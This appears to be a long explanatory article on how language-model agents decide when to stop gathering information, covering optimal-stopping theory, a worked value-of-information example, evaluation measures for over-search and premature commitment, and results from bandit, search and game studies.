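# How much language-model agents explore before they commit to an answer

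## When an agent has explored enough

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that repeatedly takes an action such as a web search, reads the result, and chooses the next action. People use agents to answer research questions, repair software, buy goods and run experiments. An agent rarely starts with all the facts its task requires, so it has to gather some of them and, at some point, stop gathering and act on what it has.

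Exploration means acting to learn something not yet known, while exploitation means using what is already known to get a result. Commitment is the step that ends information gathering, such as submitting an answer, making a purchase or settling on one approach. Exploration depth is how much information the agent gathers before commitment, counted in steps or as the share of the relevant evidence it has seen. Statisticians worked out how deep a search should go long before language models existed, and their answer is a standard for judging agents today.

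### The agent loop

Suppose someone asks an agent where the director of *Casablanca* was born. The agent searches an encyclopedia for the film and reads that Michael Curtiz directed it. It then searches for Curtiz, reads that he was born in Budapest, and submits "Budapest". Researchers call this a two-hop question because the agent cannot choose the second search until it has read the result of the first.

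*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out a pattern for agent runs that researchers still use. At each step, the model writes a thought, which is a line of reasoning such as "now I need the director's birthplace", and then names an action. The software returns an observation, which is the text that the action produced. Thoughts change nothing in the outside world, but they are added to the text that the model reads before its next step. *ReAct* allowed three actions: searching for a page, looking up the next sentence that contains a given word, and finishing with an answer. The model commits to an answer when it chooses to finish, which it may do at any step.

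The harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and limits, can also end a run. It usually sets an interaction budget, the maximum number of actions, calls or tokens the agent may use. Yao and colleagues tested Google's PaLM-540B on HotpotQA, a collection of two-hop questions. They set a limit of seven steps because they found that more did not help. Fewer than 1% of the runs that ended in a correct answer took all seven.

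In another test, when the model had not answered within the limit, the harness fell back on a majority vote among answers the model produced from memory. This raised the share of exactly correct answers from 27.4% to 35.1%. Voting without any searching reached 33.4%, so searching added little for this 2022 model, and the result depended heavily on abandoning unproductive searches.

An agent's stopping rule is whatever determines when it commits to an answer. A programmer may have written the rule explicitly, as with the seven-step limit, or an observer may have to infer it from the agent's trajectories, which are the full sequences of actions and results in its runs.

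### Bandit problems and stopping problems

The words "exploration" and "exploitation" are most familiar from the multi-armed bandit, a problem named after slot machines. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 a typical version with five buttons, one of which paid out on 60% of presses and the others on 40%. The model had to collect as much as it could, usually over 100 presses. Each press could earn a reward and gave the model information about that button. A model that tested too few buttons might miss the best one, but every extra press on a worse button lowered the total it could expect to collect.

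The *Casablanca* search is a different kind of problem, called a stopping problem, because each search takes time or money and only the final answer counts. *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, a textbook by the statistician Thomas Ferguson, traces the theory to Abraham Wald's 1945 work on statistical tests that end as soon as there is enough data. In the standard case, a statistician makes as many observations as they like, paying a fixed price for each, and then makes one decision.

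An agent judged on every choice should behave differently from one judged only on its final choice. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) illustrates this with two kinds of trial. In a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the subjects are ill and each wrong treatment harms them, so the goal is low cumulative regret, the total shortfall against the best option over all rounds. A cosmetics company testing face creams cares only about the cream it finally sells, so it needs low simple regret, the shortfall of the final recommendation alone.

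Bubeck and colleagues proved that these goals conflict: the smaller the cumulative regret a method guarantees, the larger its simple regret must be on some problems. A good bandit player tries the weaker options less and less often, but the best final recommendation requires sampling every option in proportion to the length of the trial. The conflict appears in long trials, while in short and moderate ones bandit methods can still give the better recommendation.

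Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) point out in *Selecting Computations* that bandit algorithms have no rule for when to stop, because their designers had endless sequences of trials in mind. A model's score on a bandit test is therefore weak evidence about whether it will submit an answer at the right time. In most searching, file reading and question answering, the agent's problem is deciding when to stop. Some tasks also involve the bandit problem of earning rewards while learning, such as testing advertisements on real customers.

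### The rule, and a worked example

The basic rule for a stopping problem is to continue while the expected gain in accuracy exceeds the cost of the next step. The expected gain is the value of information. When an answer is simply right or wrong, it is

expected gain = E[ highest probability of any answer after the next result ] − highest probability of any answer now

where E stands for the average over the results that the next step might bring. Information has value under this definition only if it could change the answer. The year of Curtiz's birth is worth nothing to someone who wants the city, however uncertain the year may be. Tuisov (2026), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, shows that an agent which always picks the most informative step can capture an arbitrarily small fraction of the available improvement in its decision. The benchmark in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026)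 applies the same idea to agents that question people: a good agent does not ask about everything, and looks for the few facts that its decision depends on.

In theory, the expected gain from reading more is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it reads, but real models fall short of this. In a sample of failed ReAct runs that Yao and colleagues read by hand, 23% went wrong after a search returned nothing useful and the model struggled to recover.

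The benefits and drawbacks of exploring can be compared only if they are measured in the same unit. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) subtracts a penalty for each tool call from the value of the completed task. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weigh the benefit of asking a user a question against the burden on the user. In one test in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent one point for a right answer and subtracted 0.05 for each search.

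This example uses that last price. An agent's best answer is right with probability 0.6. The agent can search a source that works with probability 0.8 and is otherwise permanently broken. A working source yields decisive evidence on 37.5% of searches, and a broken one never does. Decisive evidence raises the agent's probability of being right to 1, a gain of 0.4. A search that yields no decisive evidence leaves that probability at 0.6 but makes it more likely that the source is broken.

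Before any search, the expected gain is 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.12. That is more than 0.05, so the agent should search. If the search fails, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the source works. After n failures in a row it is

0.8 × 0.625ⁿ ÷ (0.8 × 0.625ⁿ + 0.2)

where 0.625 is the chance that a working source fails on a given search. Multiplying this probability by 0.375 × 0.4 gives the expected gain from one more search.

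| Failed searches so far | Probability that the source works | Expected gain from the next search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.091 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.074 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.057 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.041 |

After the fifth failure the next search is worth less than it costs, and the agent should give its best answer. (Zhang and colleagues, tuning a harness on practice questions, also settled on forcing an answer after five useless results in a row.)

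### Why one step ahead is enough here, and when it is not

The calculation compares answering now with searching once more and then answering. It ignores longer plans, and in principle two more searches might be worthwhile when one is not. That cannot happen in this example, because once the expected gain falls below 0.05, it stays there. Each failed search lowers the gain, and a successful one reduces it to zero because nothing remains to learn.

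Ferguson's chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* proves, by working backwards, that looking one step ahead is optimal in problems of this kind. Suppose the agent has failed five times, may make at most ten searches in all, and has a fixed amount deducted from its reward for each one. The tenth search's expected gain is less than the deduction, so the agent should skip it. The ninth is then the last search worth considering, and the same reasoning rules out each search back to the sixth. The result extends to problems without a fixed limit under mild conditions, which a bounded reward and a constant deduction satisfy. The idea dates from 1961, and *Monotone Multiple Stopping and Last-Success Problems* (2026) still treats it as central to the theory.

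Looking one step ahead fails on the *Casablanca* question. Suppose the agent's guess at the birthplace is right with probability 0.6. The film's page names the director but doesn't improve the guess, so the first search has an expected gain of zero, and an agent that looks only one step ahead would answer at once. Yet two searches carry a total penalty of 0.10 and raise the probability from 0.6 to 1.

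Hay and colleagues show that whenever looking one step ahead favours another step, the best possible policy continues too. The one-step rule therefore never continues too long, but it often stops too early, because changing a decision can take several pieces of evidence. An agent needs to look further ahead on tasks with late evidence, meaning information that could change the answer but lies many steps away or behind a tentative choice. It has to compare answering now with the best plan of any length. That comparison is easy to write down, but Tuisov notes that solving it exactly is generally as hard as the original search problem.

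### What changes the right depth

Five searches is the right limit only for the numbers in the example. If a search costs 0.10 instead of 0.05, the agent should stop after two failures. At 0.01, it should keep searching through nine.

The reliability of the source matters as much. If the source certainly works, a failed search is only bad luck, so the expected gain from searching again stays at 0.15, and the agent should search until it finds the evidence. If the source works with probability 0.3, the expected gain from the first search is 0.045, and the agent should not search at all.

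What the agent already knows has a similar effect. If its best answer is right with probability 0.9, the first search gains 0.03 on average and is not worth making. If that probability is 0.3, the agent should keep searching through seven failed searches. So a low step count is not in itself a fault, even when the agent answers without searching.

Hay and colleagues also give an upper limit on the average number of steps under the best policy, which can be calculated without estimating the source's reliability. It is the value of knowing everything divided by the penalty for each step. In the example, that is 0.4 ÷ 0.05, or eight searches. The actual average is about three, because many runs find the evidence early.

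Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested the effect of penalizing retrieval on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model could answer factual questions from memory or after one retrieval of documents. Always retrieving raised accuracy from 22.6% to 57.8%, but each retrieval reduced the reward for a right answer to between 10% and 65% of its full value. With this penalty, the average reward was 0.213 with retrieval and 0.226 without. Under a milder penalty, always retrieving would have earned more than never retrieving. The best policy was to retrieve only on questions where the chance of being right after retrieval, multiplied by the discount, was higher than the chance of being right immediately.

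That policy is hard to use in practice because the agent must know how likely its current answer is to be right. Qwen3-8B's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average, which Ding and colleagues reduced to about 3 points with a statistical adjustment. In the worked example, an agent that takes its chance of being right to be 0.9 when it is really 0.3 will answer at once, even if it applies the rule correctly, although up to seven searches would be worth making.

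### Stopping too early and searching too long

An agent can stop searching too early or too late. Premature commitment means settling on an answer while available evidence that is worth gathering could still change it. Over-search means continuing to gather information after it is no longer worth gathering. The worked example quantifies the loss from each. In each row below, the agent answers as soon as it finds decisive evidence and otherwise gives up after the stated number of searches.

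| Gives up after | Right answers | Average number of searches | Accuracy minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 searches | 60% | 0 | 0.600 |
| 1 search | 72% | 1.0 | 0.670 |
| 5 searches | 89% | 2.9 | 0.743 |
| 8 searches | 91% | 3.7 | 0.728 |
| 20 searches | 92% | 6.1 | 0.613 |

An agent that gives up after one search abandons any good source that happened to fail once. Continuing to 20 searches produces the most right answers, but it uses up nearly all of the benefit of searching. Accuracy keeps rising down the table, so accuracy alone isn't enough to detect when an agent has searched too much.

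Zhang and colleagues published an example of over-search by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2026. They had replaced every search result with an irrelevant paragraph. The model described each result as irrelevant and recalled a useful fact from memory at the sixth step, but it kept searching until it had used its budget of eight actions, and it never answered. When the harness forced it to answer the same question after five useless results, it answered correctly.

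You can't tell from one run's outcome whether the agent stopped at the right time. In the worked example, stopping after five failures is not a mistake, even though the agent will still be wrong four times in ten. An agent that guesses at once and happens to be right has still committed prematurely. Whether an agent stopped at the right time depends on what it could have known when it stopped and on the resources another step would have used.

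Many tests of agents count only right answers, so an agent loses no points by searching until it reaches the step limit and then answering, although whoever runs it still pays for every call.

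## Measuring how much an agent explored before it answered

In the worked example, the best stopping point can be calculated because the probabilities are known. Someone evaluating a real agent does not know them, and has only the trajectory and, on most benchmarks, the correct answer. The easiest measure is the number of steps the agent took. Better measures are whether the agent found the evidence it needed, when it could first have answered correctly, and which of its moves achieved nothing.

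### Steps, budget and coverage

An agent that takes few steps, or uses little of its budget, may be working efficiently or answering too soon. In *You Know What I Mean*, Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg (2026) gave nine agents the same search tasks, with a budget of ten tool calls per task. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, averaged 3.9 calls and completed 63.3% of the tasks. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, averaged 2.8 calls and completed 1.5%. Most of Llama's calls returned errors, and it usually went on to submit a wrong item.

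High counts are just as ambiguous. *MNIST-PRO*, a test from August 2026, shows an agent a canvas through small glimpses. It records coverage, the share of the canvas the agent has seen, and the revisit rate, how often the agent returns to a place it has already looked at. In one setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra averaged 61.4 moves with a revisit rate of 46.1%, so a large part of its exploration showed it nothing new. In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stopped after an average of 3.5 moves and had seen 57.7% of the canvas.

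Coverage is closer than a step count to what an evaluator wants to know, but it requires a complete list of what the agent could have seen, which nobody has for the open web. Coverage also weights irrelevant and decisive areas equally, although *Look Before You Leap* (2026) avoids this by counting only the critical states and objects in an environment. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) gives long runs diminishing credit for what they discover. It also classifies exploration as effective or wasted by how well the agent did the task, so a sensible search that ends in a wrong answer counts as waste.

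Revisiting an option is sometimes right, because a single result may be unreliable. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) simulated laboratory campaigns in which each experiment returned a noisy reading. Five language models had to divide a fixed number of experiments between new candidates and repeat tests of promising ones. Three of them used most of their experiments on repeat tests. On synthetic data, one model made the opposite mistake of trusting single readings, and all five made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy did. Since the number of experiments was fixed, counting them would not have revealed either mistake.

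### Finding the right item and choosing it

An agent can give a wrong answer because it never found the evidence or because it found the evidence and used it badly. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) separates the two by calculating the best return the agent could have earned from what it had found. It attributes the gap between that return and the best possible return to exploration, and the gap between that return and what the agent actually earned to exploitation. *Explore, Map, Remember, Decide* (2026), which tests models that move through rooms containing hazards, scores an agent's map only against the objects the agent saw. It counts stopping early as an exploration failure because stopping limits what the agent can find.

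The conversational reference grounding (CoRG) tasks that Fuchs and colleagues published in August 2026 allow the same separation in a realistic search. Each task starts from a chat between software developers in which someone mentions an item on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code. In one chat, a developer reproduces a bug in how a game library tracks the mouse, then mentions having just opened a pull request (a proposed code change) for it. The agent must find the right one among that developer's many recent pull requests.

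Fuchs and colleagues took messages that contained links, had a language model rewrite each one without its link, and kept the link as the correct answer. They used 400 such conversations and gave the agents 22 tools for searching and reading GitHub. The linked item "surfaces" when it first appears in an agent's search results or when the agent opens it directly.

| Agent | Correct | Right item surfaced | Failures before surfacing | Correct once surfaced | Average calls |
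|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.0% | 75.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% | 10.5 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 63.3% | 72.0% | 80.0% | 89.3% | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.3% | 55.8% | 86.8% | 90.7% | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 54.0% | 38.5% | 92.4% | 90.9% | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.0% | 45.0% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.3% | 49.2% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 8.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 53.8% | 79.9% | 80.9% | 6.4 |

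Most of these stronger agents' failures (70–92%) happened because their searches never turned up the right item. When it did turn up, all of them except GPT-5 mini chose it 87–91% of the time.

The figures probably exaggerate the difference, though. Grok 4.1 submitted the right item in 54.0% of its runs, but that item was recorded as surfacing in only 38.5%, so at least 15.5% of its runs ended correctly without a recorded discovery. The record may also have missed discoveries in some of the failed runs, which would then count as failures to choose the right item, not failures to find it. Gemini 3 Flash has no such obvious gap, and 70.5% of its failures still came before the right item surfaced.

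Most of the agents made their discoveries early. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had surfaced the right item in 42.8% of runs by the fourth call and in only 49.2% by the tenth. Grok had no recorded discoveries after the fourth call. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that these agents either stopped exploring or failed to come up with better searches. Sonnet averaged 8.7 calls, so in many runs it must have kept searching without success. Gemini 3 Flash improved more with further calls, from 59.5% at the fourth to 75.0% at the tenth.

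Gemini averaged 10.5 calls, using nearly its whole budget of ten on nearly every task. The average exceeds ten presumably because the count includes the final submission. Yet the right item had surfaced by the third call in 52.5% of its runs. Opus surfaced the right item almost as often with little more than a third as many calls. Their success rates differed by about four percentage points, which could be due to chance.

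Fuchs and colleagues also count excess calls, the number of calls a correct run made beyond those in the shortest correct run by any agent on the same task. Gemini averaged 6.27 excess calls and Opus 0.25. This measure excludes failed runs, and the shortest correct run may have been lucky. Opus also ran in its own harness and reached GitHub through a different interface, so the comparison doesn't isolate the models. Despite making fewer excess calls, Opus cost more per task, about $0.38 compared with about $0.07 for Gemini.

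When Fuchs and colleagues varied how many calls Gemini could make on 280 of the tasks, its success rate rose from 23.2% with one call to 63.9% with six and 73.9% with sixteen. So although many of Gemini's later calls were unnecessary, some were worth making if a right answer was valuable enough.

Agents seem to get some answers wrong because they commit too early. In 44.7% of GPT-5 mini's wrong answers, the submitted item conflicted with the conversation on a detail such as date, author or type. The model averaged only 6.4 calls, so in many of these cases it probably had calls left to look for a better match.

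### Forcing an answer after every step

Surfacing is a useful measure when the answer is a single item. Many questions require several facts or a long explanation, so no single discovery marks when the agent had enough information to answer. An evaluator can look for that point by taking the agent's context after each step and having the model answer immediately, without further tool use. Scoring these forced answers shows how early the agent could have stopped.

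Sun, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSearch*, used this procedure on short factual questions. They define the sufficient depth of a run as

sufficient depth = the smallest t for which the answer forced after step t is correct

Steps up to that point are useful, and later ones are over-search. If no forced answer is correct, the run counts as under-search, meaning the agent stopped too soon.

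How many searches are enough depends on both the question and the model. Sun and colleagues made Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model released in 2024, run a fixed number of searches. On simple questions, one search brought it close to its best accuracy. On questions that required combining facts, accuracy peaked at three searches and then fell. On the harder questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model peaked at two searches, while a 3-billion-parameter one was still improving at the largest number tested. An evaluator therefore can't find the right number of searches for one model and apply it to all the others.

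In *JET* (November 2026), Choi, Han and Lee extended the procedure to questions about how a piece of software works, where the answer is an explanation and can be partly right. They make the agent answer three times after every step and use another model, GPT-6 Luna, to score each answer against a reference answer. The "golden step" is the earliest step with the highest average score, and every tool call after it counts as over-search.

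On one of Choi and colleagues' benchmarks, Qwen3-8B averaged 18.1 tool calls per question. When the model was forced to answer partway through its runs, the average score of those answers levelled off while many runs were still going. In one run, the answer forced after the third call scored higher than the answer the model finally gave after 26 more. Choi and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and another small model to stop at the golden step of their own runs. Tool calls fell by 11–33% and scores stayed within about a point, so most of the removed calls had contributed little.

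The golden step can't show that an agent stopped too soon, because every run has a best step, even a run in which all the answers are poor. Its position is also uncertain because it depends on which of many noisy scores is highest. If the true score levels off at step 5 of a 30-step run, random variation can put the golden step anywhere from 5 to 30. When it falls after step 5, the procedure counts too few steps as over-search.

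Every version of the procedure also has the problem that the evaluator knows the correct answer and the agent doesn't. In the earlier worked example, an answer forced before any search would be correct in 60% of runs, and every search in those runs would count as over-search. But the agent had good reason to search, because it couldn't tell whether its guess was correct. Forced answers measure how much searching was unnecessary in hindsight, which is usually more than the agent could have avoided.

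Runs labelled as under-search also need checking, because an agent may have had the necessary evidence and misread it, in which case more searching might not have helped. *Search Wisely* (2025) counts any step as under-search if the model answered it without searching and got it wrong, which includes reasoning errors. *MetaRAG* (2026) has a language model read the evidence and the answer, and tells it not to report under-search when the evidence already supported the correct answer. This tests premature commitment better, provided that the judging model reads the evidence correctly.

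An evaluator could instead compare token use with accuracy directly. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) treats a rising number of tokens per correct answer as a sign of over-search, but notes that the acceptable number depends on the use and is higher for a medical diagnosis than for casual conversation. This number can rise even when a search is worthwhile. In the worked example, the first search raises accuracy from 60% to 72%, an increase of one fifth, and is worth making at the stated price. If it increases token use by more than a fifth, the number of tokens per correct answer still rises.

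### Classifying each move

Forced answers require a known correct answer for every question and many extra model calls. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduces a measure that uses only the agent's actions, in an environment that the evaluator can see completely.

The agent moves one cell at a time on a grid map, up, down, left or right. Some cells contain tasks, and a task may require the agent to complete others first. For example, cooking tomato pasta with cheese requires the tomato pasta, which requires pasta and sauce. The tasks have random names such as "B4KD", so a model can't use what it knows about cooking to guess their order. When the agent enters a cell with a task, it learns which tasks come directly before and after that one, but not where they are. The run succeeds when the agent completes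 a final goal task, and fails if the agent uses up a hidden budget of three moves for every open cell on the map.

A task is pending when the agent has found it and completed its prerequisites but has not yet gone back to complete it. Each moment falls into one of four cases, which determine where the agent could usefully go.

| Case | Situation | Useful destinations | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
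| 1 | No task is pending | Unvisited cells | Explore |
| 2 | The goal is pending | The goal's cell | Exploit |
| 3 | Other tasks are pending and no unvisited cells remain | Cells of the pending tasks | Exploit |
| 4 | Other tasks are pending and unvisited cells remain | Both kinds of cell | Either |

Unvisited cells here are only those the agent knows it can reach. The fourth case allows both choices because the agent would need the whole map to know whether a short detour through new cells is better than going straight to a pending task, and the measure is meant to flag only moves that no reasonable strategy would include.

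A move is an error if it neither enters a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one. This rule is enough when there is only one destination. With two, an agent can walk back and forth between them forever, always getting closer to one or the other. Park and colleagues therefore keep track of the no-progress segment, which is everything the agent has done since it last completed a pending task or entered an unvisited cell. For each segment they calculate a stale score:

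S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of separate loops the agent has closed. It equals the number of different connections between cells that the agent has used, minus the number of different cells it has visited, plus one. e counts every crossing of a connection after the second, and n counts every visit to a cell after the second. The first two crossings aren't counted because an efficient explorer of an unknown map may need to go down each passage and come back. When there are several destinations, a move that gets closer to one of them is still an error if it raises the stale score.

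Park and colleagues calculate the stale score for an agent that walks back and forth along three visited cells in a row (left, middle and right), starting on the left. An unvisited cell lies beyond each end of the row, and no task is pending.

| Move | Cell reached | c | e | n | Stale score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
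| 3 | Middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Middle | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | Right | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The fifth move crosses the left connection and reaches the middle cell, each for the third time, so the score rises by two. The sixth move crosses the right connection for the third time. Both moves are errors, and they are exploration errors because no task is pending (case 1). The agent's exploration error over this path is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33.

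Errors in cases 2 and 3 count as exploitation errors, and errors in case 4 count as both exploration and exploitation errors. A run's exploration error is the number of exploration errors divided by the number of steps in cases 1 and 4. Its exploitation error is the number of exploitation errors divided by the number of steps in cases 2, 3 and 4.

The measure is lenient. In the example, the agent turned away from an unvisited cell on the third move without penalty. The measure also can't detect premature commitment, because the agent never submits an answer and the run continues until the agent reaches the goal or exhausts the budget. The exploration error measures how inefficiently an agent looks around, so it complements forced answers but can't replace them.

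### Exploration errors and success

In April 2026, Park and colleagues reported results for 13 models. Seven came from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, each in three sizes, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B), three from Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash and 3.1 Flash Lite) and three from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5). The best of them reached the goal in every run.

Models with lower exploration errors succeeded much more often. A straight line relating success to the logarithm of the exploration error accounted for almost 95% of the variation in success between models (R² = 0.947). The same analysis using the exploitation error accounted for less than 1% (R² = 0.006).

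The task itself produces much of this contrast. An agent can't complete a goal it hasn't found, so poor exploration prevents success. An agent that finds very little also has few pending tasks to mishandle, so it can still fail with a low exploitation error. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the result "aligns with the structure of our task".

The move budget further strengthens the link between exploration error and failure. A failed run uses the full budget of three moves per open cell, and at most a third of those moves can enter a cell for the first time. The rest revisit cells, which is when errors occur, while a successful run can end before many errors accumulate. Failure may therefore raise the exploration error as well as result from it. The R² of 0.947 is good evidence that the measure captures what matters on these maps, but it doesn't show that exploration matters more than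 exploitation in general.

A smaller test with four maps suggests that the link between exploration error and success is weaker outside the main experiment. Park and colleagues replaced the random task names with meaningful ones from pasta recipes. GPT-4.1's exploration error fell from 0.284 to 0.177 and its success rose from 15% to 45%, which is consistent with the main result. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's exploration error rose from 0.181 to 0.241, but its success stayed at 25%. With 20 runs in each condition, these differences are only suggestive.

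Changing how much a model explores is a more direct test than comparing different models. Park and colleagues wrote four versions of the instructions that differed only in their advice on strategy. The base version gave none, and the others told the agent to prioritize unvisited cells, prioritize pending tasks, or balance the two. For GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, they report that telling it to prioritize pending tasks gave the lowest exploitation error, while telling it to prioritize unvisited cells gave the lowest exploration error and the highest success rate.

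Park and colleagues report on their project page that the exploration instructions raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 63% to 80% and lowered its exploration error from 0.123 to 0.099. The size of the fall in error is uncertain, because elsewhere they give the model's error without such instructions as 0.297, at the same 63% success rate. Still, the higher success rate with the instructions suggests that the model failed partly because it explored too little.

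Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal in every run, but they explored differently. They spent similar shares of their steps exploring during the first half of a run. After that, Gemini explored more than Opus, which tended to head straight for the goal using information it had already gathered. On one map, Opus went back through cells it had visited, although an equally short route led through unvisited ones.

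Opus could have explored the new cells with no extra effort. Doing so would not have helped if it had already found the goal and completed everything the goal required, but if it still had tasks to find, it missed information that might have shortened its search.

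## Comparing agents with simple search rules

Park and colleagues' measure flags moves that no reasonable strategy would include, but it doesn't show how much a reasonable strategy would have achieved. Researchers can find that out by running a few-line program on the agent's task with the same budget.

The comparison is clearest on an artificial task with a known maximum score. An agent may score badly on it because it explored too little, because the budget was too small, or because the task was too hard. If a simple program does well with the same budget, then the budget was large enough and the task was not too hard. When the program reaches 94% of the maximum score and the agent reaches 58%, the program has found better answers than the agent without extra steps or any intelligence.

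The gap may also have causes other than poor exploration. *DORA Explorer* (2026), which proposes a way to make models explore more, points out that a program acts on the task directly, while a model must act through text and can lose points for malformed answers. A model may also misread the results it has collected.

Most tests of this kind run for a fixed number of steps, so the agent doesn't decide when to stop. It commits by settling on one option or region and staying there for the remaining steps.

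### Bandits and suffix failures

In their five-button bandit test, Krishnamurthy and colleagues compared the language models with standard algorithms, including the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule and a greedy rule. The UCB rule adds a bonus to each button's average payout, with larger bonuses for buttons it has pressed less often, and presses the button with the highest total. The greedy rule tries each button once, then always presses the one with the best average so far.

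The greedy rule can get stuck after trying each button once. The best button pays out on 60% of presses, so its first press fails 40% of the time. There is an 87% chance that at least one of the other four buttons pays out on its first press. If both happen, the other button's average stays above zero while the best button's average stays at zero, so the rule never presses the best button again. This alone causes about 35% of runs to fail.

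Krishnamurthy and colleagues use the term "suffix failure" for a run in which the agent never presses the best button again after some early point. Running for longer can't fix this, because an agent that doesn't press the best button gets no evidence that it is the best. In 5 of 10 runs with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) never pressed the best button in the second half. The greedy rule failed this way in 48% of runs and UCB in 2%.

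Total reward over 100 presses did not reveal the problem. GPT-4's median reward was higher than UCB's because the runs that happened to settle on the best button early did very well. In a longer test of 500 presses, more than 60% of GPT-4's runs ended in suffix failures, and its reward fell well behind UCB's. The opposite problem occurred in two other set-ups, where GPT-4 was asked for a probability for each button. It kept pressing all five about equally often without using what it had learned.

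Only GPT-4 explored satisfactorily, and only when its prompt included a hint to balance exploration and exploitation, repeated instructions to reason step by step, and a summary of how often it had pressed each button and that button's average reward. With this prompt, it had suffix failures 3% of the time in 40 runs of 200 presses, compared with 12% when it received the raw list of results instead of the summary.

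### Reading the results and acting on them

The effect of the summary suggests that GPT-4 had trouble reading its own history. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) tested this by separating exploration from exploitation. To test exploitation, they gave models a full set of results for five buttons and asked which button had done best. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, and did worse as the list of results grew, while GPT-5 mini was right every time. So part of the apparent failure to explore in 2024 was a failure to do the arithmetic, which newer models have overcome on problems of this size.

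In harder tasks, the best choice depended on a described situation, such as which objects were in a room. Even GPT-5.2 chose worse on these tasks than linear regression, a standard statistical method that fits straight lines to data. Linear regression was itself right only about 70% of the time.

To test exploration, Harris and Slivkins asked models to pick a few promising candidates from a huge set, then had UCB choose among them. In one task, the options were 1,682 films and the rewards came from real viewers' ratings. Over 1,000 rounds, ten films picked by Mistral-7B, a small open model, earned about 735 points, compared with 570 for ten random films. Models are therefore useful for narrowing down a large set of options with meaningful names. But this test measures whether a model can identify options worth trying, not whether it keeps exploring after finding a decent one.

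In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2, a family of open Google models from 2024, on a task with ten buttons and 50 presses. The versions with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried 6.5 buttons on average, and the 2-billion version tried four. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the tenth press.

The smallest model also had what Schmied and colleagues call frequency bias. It tended to choose the button that appeared most often in its history, regardless of that button's reward. It did so 96% of the time in their test, compared with 14% for the largest model.

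The largest model had a different problem. Schmied and colleagues told it to write out the UCB rule, calculate the value of each button and act on the result. It identified the right button 87% of the time, but when it did, it chose that button in only 21% of cases. In 58%, it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. They call this a gap between knowing and doing. An agent's written reasoning can therefore describe a sensible search that the agent does not carry out.

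Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behaviour more likely, reduced the greediness. Training on the payouts raised the share of buttons that the smallest model tried from 40% to about 50%. Adding a bonus point for each new button it pressed raised the share to 70%. Making the models press every button once at the start also greatly improved their results, so they could often choose well once they had the information.

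Trying few buttons can work well. With 20 buttons, the largest model tried only 45% of them, but after 50 presses both larger models had lost less reward than UCB. UCB has to press every button once before it can use what it has learned, and here that took 20 of its 50 presses. Schmied and colleagues attribute the models' advantage to the short test. An agent with a small budget may likewise do better to settle for a good option than to look for the best.

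### Discovering new combinations

In a bandit problem, the agent sees all the options from the start. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) used a more open-ended task, the video game *Little Alchemy 2*. The player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines them to make new elements, which can be combined in turn. There are 720 elements, and only about 1.3% of possible pairs produce anything, so random attempts rarely work.

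| Player | Elements found |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (December 2024) | 177 |
| Humans | 42 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |

Each model had 500 attempts. The human figure also covers up to 500 attempts per player, but most people stopped long before that: 29,493 players made 4.7 million attempts, an average of about 159 each. So GPT-4o and the Llama models found fewer elements than people did despite making far more attempts, and o1 found more than people partly because it made more attempts.

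Pan and colleagues compared two ways of choosing which elements to combine. A player can pick elements it has seldom used, or elements likely to lead to many others. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one. People did both, but GPT-4o and the Llama models gave almost no weight to what an element might lead to. o1 gave it more weight than people did. Making the models' output more random led them to try more new pairs, but most produced nothing.

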